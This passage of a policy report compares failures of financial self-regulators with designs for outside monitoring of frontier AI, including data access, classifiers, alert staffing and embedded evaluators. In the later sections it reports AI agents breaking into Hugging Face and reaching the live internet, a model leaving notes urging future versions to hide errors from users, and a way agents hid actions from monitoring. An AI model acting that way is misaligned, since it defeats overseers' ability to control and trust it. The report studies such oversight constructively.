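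FINRA's special committee found that between 2003 and 2005 the organization received credible information from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that an offshore bank's certificates counted as securities under American law, and so doubted their authority to investigate. But the NASD plainly had authority over the brokerage selling them, and could have asked what the brokerage knew about where the money went.

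The SEC's examiners in Fort Worth, by contrast, suspected a Ponzi scheme from 1997 and examined the brokerage four times in eight years. A summary sheet from their October 2004 examination shows that the firm had earned $26.9 million so far that year for referring customers to the certificates, compared with $10.4 million in commissions. The sheet marks the case for referral to the enforcement staff.

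For years, referrals of this kind produced no results. The Inspector General's 2010 report on Stanford found that enforcement managers preferred cases they could finish quickly, because they believed headquarters judged them on the number they brought. The former head of enforcement in Fort Worth, who had helped turn down earlier requests to investigate, later represented Stanford briefly, until the SEC's ethics office told him he could not. The SEC shut the business down in February 2009, about 12 years after its own examiners had warned about it.

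A new monitor can therefore detect a problem and still achieve nothing if the office that receives its referral has other priorities. That office needs a deadline and a duty to record why it declines a case, and someone outside the office should read those records.

According to Investment Executive, FINRA's special committee recommended that it make fraud detection central to its examinations, widen its jurisdiction and end its "near-total reliance" on data from member firms. FINRA created an office for fraud detection and market intelligence. The SEC brought its scattered tips and referrals into one system and tightened the rules for advisers who hold their clients' assets, in many cases requiring surprise checks by an independent accountant. But a bill to put investment advisers under an SRO stalled in Congress in 2012, so the reforms left in place the division of responsibility that had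 helped Madoff.

### Forged bank statements at Peregrine

Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker in Iowa. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole from customers for almost 20 years and left a shortfall of about $215 million when the firm collapsed in July 2012. The National Futures Association, the self-regulatory organization for futures firms, was responsible for auditing Peregrine under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

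Futures brokers must keep customers' money separate from their own. To check this, NFA auditors compared Peregrine's books with its bank statements and then wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, which is a standard and sensible audit step. But Wasendorf had forged the statements and given the auditors a post office box he controlled as the bank's address. He received their letter and sent back a forged confirmation that matched the statements.

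The fraud ended when the NFA began confirming balances electronically, directly with banks. Wasendorf knew the real figure would come out. He attempted suicide and left a confession, and a court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

The NFA commissioned a review from Berkeley Research Group, an independent consultancy, which reported in January 2013. The review judged that the auditors had been competent and had followed the procedures, though it recommended many improvements. Training the same people to follow the same procedures more carefully might therefore have changed nothing. The NFA and the futures exchanges began requiring daily reports of customer balances directly from the banks rather than from the firms, and gained the right to view the accounts online.

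The same man supplied both the information Peregrine's auditors got from the firm and the information that appeared to come from its bank. An AI monitor that compares a developer's safety report with logs the developer selected would be in a similar position.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

After each of these failures, the United States kept its private regulators but tightened control over them. Other countries changed how they divided the work between public and private bodies.

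Britain built a two-tier system under the Financial Services Act 1986. The government passed most of its powers to the Securities and Investments Board, a private company that the industry paid for. The board recognised five self-regulating organisations (SROs), each covering a different part of the business, such as fund management or the sale of life insurance. Most firms joined the SRO for their trade and followed its rulebook.

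Two scandals discredited the system. After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in November 1991, it emerged that he had taken more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds. The SRO for fund managers had authorised firms that handled the money. Between 1988 and 1994, sales staff also persuaded large numbers of people to leave or turn down good workplace pensions and buy worse private ones. Their firms had to compensate more than a million customers, at a cost of nearly £12 billion. The SROs for that part of the industry were supervising those firms at the time.

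In 1993 the board's chairman, Andrew Large, published a review that called for the board to lead the SROs more firmly. The Labour government elected in 1997 abandoned the two-tier system instead. Gordon Brown, the finance minister, told Parliament that the system was confusing and lacked a clear division of responsibility. He turned the board into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which absorbed the SROs and took over bank supervision from the Bank of England. The FSA received its full legal powers in December 2001. It was still legally a company funded by the industry, but the Treasury appointed its board and its powers came from Parliament.

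Moving to a single public regulator, the FSA, cleared up the confusion over responsibility but did not fix the problems with the quality of supervision. In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock. The following March, the FSA's own internal auditors reported that its supervision of the bank had fallen below an acceptable standard. Supervisors had met the bank too seldom, kept poor records and failed to press it on its dependence on short-term borrowing. Parliament broke up the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two public bodies.

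Australia had a narrower problem. The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) ran almost all of the country's share trading, monitored it for abuse and disciplined brokers. It had also been a listed company since 1998. Broker failures in 2008 drew criticism of its supervision, but the decisive issue was that the government wanted to license rival exchanges, which could hardly accept surveillance by a competitor.

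Surveillance of trading therefore passed from ASX to the public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), on 1 August 2010. ASIC could then monitor several exchanges at once, and Chi-X, a competitor to ASX, opened the following year. ASX continued to enforce its rules for listed companies. The industry, rather than the taxpayer, pays for ASIC's surveillance.

In 2019, a royal commission into misconduct in banking and finance reported that ASIC had been too ready to negotiate with large companies when it should have taken them to court. This criticism concerned enforcement against financial firms, not market surveillance, so it does not show that the 2010 transfer was a mistake.

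Canada kept private regulation. One SRO oversaw investment dealers and trading on the exchanges, and another oversaw mutual fund dealers. A company that sold both shares and funds often needed two legal entities, two sets of compliance staff and two regulators, and a customer with a complaint might not know which regulator to approach. The provincial securities regulators, which supervise the SROs, consulted on the problem in 2020 and decided in 2021 to combine the two organizations.

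The two Canadian SROs merged on 1 January 2023 to form the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization. The provinces used the merger to give the public a stronger role. Most of the new body's directors, including the chair, must be independent of the industry, and a panel represents investors. Canada's reformers thought the main faults were the gaps between the two SROs and the industry's influence over them, and that fixing these did not require a public agency to take over the daily work. It is too early to know whether they were right, because the merger is less than four years old and frauds like Madoff's and Peregrine's stayed hidden for much longer.

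### Whether public regulators do better

These cases cannot show whether public or private regulators do better in general. Nobody has counted the frauds that either kind prevented, inquiries tend to follow disasters, and the countries changed several things at once. The record does include a few frauds that both kinds of regulator had a chance to catch.

The SEC, a public agency, did no better than FINRA, an industry-run body, in the Madoff and Stanford cases. On Madoff, FINRA examined the wrong part of the business, and the SEC examined the right part but accepted false answers. On Stanford, FINRA's staff doubted their authority, and the SEC's managers ignored their own examiners. The Stanford case also involved former SEC regulators working for those they once oversaw, a common complaint about industry-run bodies.

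By contrast, industry control explains much of the NASD's failure over Nasdaq prices, which the SEC eventually corrected. But the SEC had supervised the NASD throughout, and its backstop powers did not help until somebody gave it a reason to use them. It began its investigation only after academics and journalists had done much of the early work with data available to outsiders.

Two watchers should be less likely than one to miss a fraud. If each misses 30 percent of serious frauds and their errors are unrelated, only 9 percent will get past both. If both rely on the same false records, the figure could stay close to 30 percent, and it may even rise if each is less careful because the other is watching. The unsent 2004 letter to the NASD would have given the SEC evidence that did not come from Madoff, which would have been more useful than another visit to his office.

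The financial crisis of 2008 adds a case in which the public regulator had little power over the firms. From 2004 the SEC supervised the country's five largest independent investment banks under a program that they had joined voluntarily. By September 2008 one had gone bankrupt and two others had sold themselves or agreed to do so. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program that month, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the banks could opt in or out of supervision. Although the SEC was a public agency, it could not rely on compulsory membership for this program, as FINRA, a private body, could.

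### Graham Steele's argument and the reply to it

In his September 2026 essay *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, former US Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could do part of the work but "never the entire thing". He thinks AI clearly needs more regulation, but worries that policymakers in a hurry will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Two days later, the Roosevelt Institute, which had published Steele's piece, described AI self-regulation, media concentration and loopholes for prediction markets as problems of corporate power in *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026).

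The history supports his main conclusion. The NASD had thousands of members, and its dealers still steered it towards their own interests. A body for frontier AI would have far fewer members to balance one another. The gap that Madoff used also suggests an SRO needs a public authority that can investigate problems beyond its members. The history gives much less support to the idea that a public agency would catch what an SRO misses.

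The best reply to Steele was published in April, before his essay. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a federally supervised SRO for AI and distinguishes it from voluntary self-regulation. Most of the leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates work on risk. But as Thomas explained in Lawfare, the Forum lacks the statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that an SRO would have. On this view, the collapse of the SEC's voluntary program for investment banks supports creating a body like FINRA.

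Thomas also answers the charge that industry would control such a body. He writes that any scheme faces that risk, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby over AI policy largely out of sight. An SRO would at least give the government and outside parties a formal role in a public process. Industry funding would also let it pay market salaries, which it would need to do because the people who can assess a frontier model could work for its developer instead. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) adds that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. The newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA and other SROs a year earlier.

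The reply works well against critics who say an SRO lets the industry judge itself. It works less well against Steele, who already allows an SRO a narrow role. The two men disagree mainly about what other institutions must exist alongside it. A supervised SRO needs a supervisor with its own experts and its own access to evidence, and the United States does not yet have one for AI. If Congress created the SRO first and put off creating the supervisor, the result could resemble the SEC's position before 1975, except that the government might be unable to carry out a threat to intervene. Ramzanali and Lenhart would instead start with a new expert agency that enforces safety testing along with rules on competition and data.

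After the 2008 crisis, Saule Omarova, a law professor and frequent critic of large banks, argued that financial companies understood the risks they were creating better than any regulator could, so they should take responsibility for managing them within a wider system of public rules. Her model was industries that form a "community of fate", in which one company's disaster hurts all the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators of American nuclear plants set up a body to inspect one another, because another accident anywhere could have ended the industry. Banks had less reason to police their rivals, since they could expect the government to rescue the largest of them. Frontier developers may be closer to the nuclear operators, because a serious incident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete fiercely for customers, which nuclear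 plants mostly did not, so each developer has a reason to want inspectors to be stricter with its rivals than with itself.

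## Deciding what an outside monitor must be able to see

Peregrine's founder fooled his auditors because he controlled the records they checked, so the designer of an AI monitor has to decide early which records the monitor will see and who will supply them. More access isn't always better, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and business plans, and any monitor that reads conversations will read a lot of innocent ones.

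Stein and Dunlop sorted information about a model after its release into three kinds: who uses the model, how they use it, and what harm results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses a similar division and finds that developers disclose little of any kind. Someone designing outside monitoring needs to divide the records more finely, because different companies hold them and some records expose far more than others.

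### The records a monitor could ask for

Account and usage patterns are the least intrusive data to share. Developers know when an account opened, how its owner pays and how heavily it uses a model, and cloud companies hold some of this data for customers who use the model through them. The data might show a hundred new accounts behaving identically, but not what anyone asked for. A rival who saw it would also learn who a developer's customers are. Stein and Dunlop say hosts are reluctant to share such data because of competition and privacy, but point out that card companies already send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics.

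Flagged conversations are better evidence, since a reviewer can see what the user wanted and whether the model helped. The developer usually holds them, although some business customers now keep their own. Reading them intrudes heavily on users' privacy. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford team studying its chatbot, Claude, found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations, most often when seeking professional guidance on matters such as law or money.

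AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Their logs record actions as well as text. The developer may hold the model's side of the log while the customer holds the rest, such as changes on its own servers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that after a serious incident investigators may also need the scaffolding code, which connects the model to its tools, and deeper access to the model itself. This could expose valuable trade secrets, so the paper suggests that investigators could work with the model on the developer's premises. Stein and Dunlop mention a case for monitoring only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would leave most private conversations alone, but the monitor would miss someone who got dangerous help from an ordinary chatbot.

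Incident records show harm that has happened or nearly happened. Companies, users, journalists and public databases each hold some, and a few laws require developers to report the worst cases. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5 percent. Outsiders, including journalists, users and regulators, revealed the rest. Internal monitoring probably catches a larger share than this, because a company that catches its own mistake has little reason to publicise it. Even so, the figure is a good reason to let outsiders report directly to the monitor.

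A monitor needs usage figures as well as incident counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a system that has become more harmful can look the same in incident data as one that has become more popular. Incident reports can also expose victims and security weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems in other fields allow anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. It also advises weighing the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them.

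Only the developer can see how its own staff and agents use a model. An outsider with records of this use would learn about tests that went wrong, but also about unreleased models and research plans. Customer privacy is much less of a problem here. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data. METR can therefore learn a good deal about internal use.

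Patterns across several developers are the last candidate, and nobody holds a record of them.

### How developers monitor their own systems

Most monitoring begins with classifiers, programs that score requests and responses for signs of misuse. A high score may block an answer or flag the conversation, and staff can then review the account's other activity and close the account. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports about some of the misuse they have stopped. Other companies' security teams can learn from these reports, but the developer chooses which cases to include, so the reports don't show how much misuse it missed.

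Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to the company's most capable models, says that staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. An outside monitor should have the same kind of log, so that someone can check what its own staff have read.

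Developers also watch internal use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March, OpenAI's monitoring system was reviewing agents' sessions after they ended and sending suspicious ones to people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a wider system covering internal use of the company's coding agent, evaluations, and all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward). When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

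OpenAI also replayed the record of an earlier incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new system raised an alert at a point in the record more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. Both results come from OpenAI, but in November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups will assess its monitoring systems, among other things.

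### Summaries that protect privacy

A developer can also study conversations in bulk without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in steps:

1. A model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts.
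3. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
4. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

The tool correctly categorized 94 percent of nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost roughly $490,000 at that price. Anthropic used the tool to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked ordinary, and the company could see the abuse only by looking at them together.

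To protect privacy, the summaries include a group only if it has a minimum number of accounts. This makes them safe to share, but it would probably hide one person seeking help with a weapon. The published results also left out business customers, including everyone who uses the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API), where some serious misuse could occur.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR try the tool. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The results depended on how a researcher worded each question, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that the tool's descriptions sometimes overstate safety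 problems, partly because the instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups. It let the researchers see most evidence of misuse but held back descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. That was reasonable for data it was about to publish. But a safety monitor would want those descriptions, so it needs confidential access of a kind the pilot did not offer.

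The privacy of the summaries is disputed. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that an attack on a local copy of the system recovered the medical history in up to 65 percent of a set of synthetic chats, and they consider protections of this type insufficient. Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system possible but impractical. A designer should probably treat the summaries as sensitive data and restrict who receives them, even if they contain no names.

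### Data the developer does not have

Many business customers have had zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. This protects a bank's client files or a hospital's records, but it leaves little for anyone to monitor afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safety checks for these customers cover one interaction at a time, and that some serious risks can be seen only across several.

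In June, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Customers objected. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had predicted the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business if competitors did not follow. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and released an early version in late November.

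Under the new system, customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer gets the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic gets an alert but cannot see the data behind it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies wanted their own staff to review the flags because rules restrict who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material.

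OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which reports only the type and severity of a problem to the company. Its rollout began in September, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI is also testing a way to hide customers' data from itself even while a model processes it.

These systems protect privacy and improve on checking each interaction alone, but they make an outside monitor's job harder. If the monitor asks the developer for a flagged conversation, the developer may truthfully answer that it cannot open the conversation. The person reviewing the flag works for the customer, which is fine if a thief has stolen the customer's password, but much less so if the customer's own management is behind the misuse. OpenAI can still act against an account based on the alert, but customers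 choose whether to share anything more.

If the law gave the monitor rights only over developers, the monitor would therefore miss some of the best evidence. The law could also require customers to keep flagged records for a fixed period and hand them over when a body with legal power asks. Brokers already do something similar when the SEC or FINRA asks who is behind a customer code in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

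This difficulty is greater when a model runs on machines the customer controls, because the developer may receive no record of its use unless the contract requires one. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded, even a contract cannot secure that record, since anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware. A monitor attached to the developer will not see this use, and would have to rely on cloud companies, incident reports and what researchers can learn from the model's outputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes ways to embed patterns in outputs so that investigators can trace them to a particular model. This could help after an incident if investigators have the output.

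### Why trade surveillance is easier

Brokers report share orders in a common format with a code for each customer, so FINRA's programs can search billions of orders for a known pattern. AI conversations have no common format. They may be in any language and run from one line to hundreds of pages, and an agent may take many actions for each instruction.

AI developers also have no common code for each user. One person may have accounts with several developers, and one business account may carry requests from thousands of people whom the developer cannot tell apart. Brokers have to know who their customers are, but an AI developer may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card.

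The rules are also less settled for AI. Spoofing has a legal definition, although an analyst still has to judge the trader's intent. Much of what counts as AI misuse depends on each company's usage policy. Someone who asks how a piece of malware works could be a criminal, a student or a member of the security team trying to stop it. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models require some providers to collect and analyse data after release, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that neither specifies a method for the analysis. Two competent monitors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same records.

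Even so, AI monitoring has one problem that trade surveillance used to share. When misuse is spread over several providers, every one of them may miss it, because each sees only a fragment that looks harmless. Better classifiers at each company may not help if the fragment is harmless by itself. Public incident databases cover the whole industry, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) credits them with identifying incidents that providers' monitoring may miss. But they rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures, which usually come after the harm.

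An outside monitor could add most here, since rivals are unlikely to show each other their customers' activity. Developers could begin by sending it short alerts in a common format, with the type of activity, its severity, the time and a code for the account, rather than a full record of everyone's conversations. The two companies' new systems already produce similar alerts. The codes would be the hard part, because they match only if every developer derives them from the same facts about a customer. Even a modest scheme would create a list of suspected wrongdoers, many of them innocent, that hackers and governments would both want. The scheme should therefore start with at most a few severe kinds of misuse.

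### A worked example of alerts and reviewers

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier models handle 1 billion sessions a day and that one in a million, or 1,000 a day, is harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, the detector raises about 1 million false alerts a day and 950 true ones, so only about one alert in 1,050 is real.

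If a reviewer can check 50 alerts a day, checking every alert would take about 20,000 reviewers. The designer therefore adds a second, independent screen, which keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a day | 1,000 | About 1 billion |
| After the detector | 950 | About 1 million |
| After the second screen | 855 | About 10,000 |

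That leaves about 10,855 cases a day, or work for about 217 reviewers. The monitor would need about 300 reviewers to cover all seven days of the week, since each works five. Roughly one case in 13 would be real, so the reviewers would read more than 3.6 million harmless sessions a year.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the second screen being independent of the detector. If its makers trained it on the same examples, both will tend to flag the same harmless sessions. If the second screen kept 10 percent of the false alerts instead of 1 percent, the monitor would need about 2,000 reviewers a day. The amount of real misuse has much less effect on staffing. With only 100 harmful sessions a day, the monitor would still need about 200 reviewers, and each would find a real case about twice a week.

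A body of FINRA's size could employ 300 reviewers, but a non-profit with a few people inside each developer could not. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organizations can carry out even rigorous one-off assessments of frontier models. The automated screening also has to run on the developer's or customer's systems, where the conversations already are, because copying a billion sessions a day to an outside body would create an enormous new store of private data. In practice, the outside monitor would therefore see the alerts that remain after screening, or a sample of them.

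The monitor would then depend on the developer's own detector, and random checks would not reveal how good that detector was. In the example, the detector misses 50 harmful sessions among the roughly 999 million it does not flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 20 million unflagged sessions to find one. Planted tests would work better. With the developer's general consent but no warning of the dates, the monitor could run sessions that it knows should raise an alert and count how many do. A small team could do this without reading any customer's conversations, though the tests would provide little evidence about kinds of misuse the team had not thought of.

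The monitor would also have to decide which cases to pass on. Even if its reviewers made no mistakes, it would confirm 855 cases a day, or more than 300,000 a year. FINRA, by comparison, referred 1,729 matters in 2025. Many of the sessions would come from the same accounts, and developers could deal with most of them by closing those accounts. The rest would go to a public agency, which would need enough investigators to keep them from languishing like the early referrals on Stanford.

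## Outside evaluators invited in by the companies

An outside monitor can't run planted tests, or find out why an alert led to no action, without people who can see a developer's internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow some embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and records. Both companies promised this in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The terms they later signed differ greatly.

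### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. Altman promised "employee-like access", and critics have since held OpenAI to that promise.

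The pledges did not specify what evaluators could publish. Ten days later OpenAI issued principles for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include giving the company time to fix a problem before the findings are published. Security researchers often accept such a delay because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, although Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

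### The White House Accord and its dates

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company will:

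1. monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find

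The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and a planned industry body has the same purpose. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

The Accord's deadlines date from 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. Reuters reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the aim is for the board committee to meet by then too.

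The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first be able to check the company only against its existing policies. The auditor's job has also changed. The Accord asks for an assessment of whether the controls work, which a company could satisfy with an occasional review, while the auditor in the December statement is hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds much more like continuous observation. A company that wanted to do the minimum would presumably follow the Accord's description.

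### The Paris declaration

In November several governments and ten AI companies endorsed another voluntary text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the governments, and Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies. Global News also names Japan and Microsoft. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk information in a standard format, so that people can compare models.

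The early warnings would send information about serious incidents beyond the company, whereas the Accord's reports go only to its own board. But the declaration is not binding, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but expected them to fail without regulators to follow up.

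### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, and they vary by evaluator. Evaluators with the least access carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR has similar publishing rights to the middle level and much wider access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, starts at the lowest level. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and assess whether they behave as intended.

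| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | What it needs to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | At an early stage, and more limited than METR's |
| Duration | Not reported | One review, which may lead to more | Not reported |
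| Staff | Six | Not reported | Not reported |
| Funding | Donations | Not reported | Anthropic pays |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Only with approval | More limited than METR's |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Anthropic controls it through approval | Not reported |
| Duty to tell a regulator | None reported | None reported | None reported |

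METR's six people have desks and company computers, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. According to Clubic, the team works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because the evaluators may also work with rivals, but it says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

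### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, each with a defined assignment. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are good enough.

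| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreed models, periods and claims, and approved staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Versions of the model from one training run, with records of its behaviour and of the monitoring | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Six weeks |
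| Staff | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Funding | Not reported | Not reported | Donations | Not reported |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Yes, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Redaction | Confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material |
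| Duty to tell a regulator | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

METR can choose its own priorities within the training run. It also expects to test whether OpenAI's monitoring catches bad behaviour, although Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the companies were still discussing the scope of that work. Transluce plans to return in 2027 to study how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether to release a model.

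An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits when Apollo can publish what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the company's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

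The rule stops Apollo from publishing gossip or a misunderstanding as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep out of the report any instruction that a manager gave aloud and nobody wrote down. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal therefore matters because it at least lets readers know that something is missing.

That right is also an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

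### Why evaluators want to be inside

Most outside testing used to happen just before a model's release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. These tests are often weak because outside evaluators tend to get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

More time before release would not solve the whole problem. Developers may use a new model internally well before releasing it, and METR argued in January 2025 that models can already be dangerous at that stage. Some evidence also appears only during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. A tester who received only the finished model could easily have missed this.

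The early results support the case. In the summer test at OpenAI, the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, whose results METR published in March, also found new vulnerabilities.

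In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the estimate drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. This work was separate from the embedding agreement, but it shows what outsiders can learn from a company's own records.

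Invited evaluators have also published criticism of their hosts' work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the overall risk. This is a good sign of METR's independence, but it is much weaker evidence that evaluators who need the company's approval to publish are independent.

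### Access that the company defines

Most of the criticism concerns OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest staff to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

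Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of an evaluator's team. It also notes that OpenAI admits METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The assignments are also already useful, since a small team with a precise question may well learn more than one that explores the company without a specific focus.

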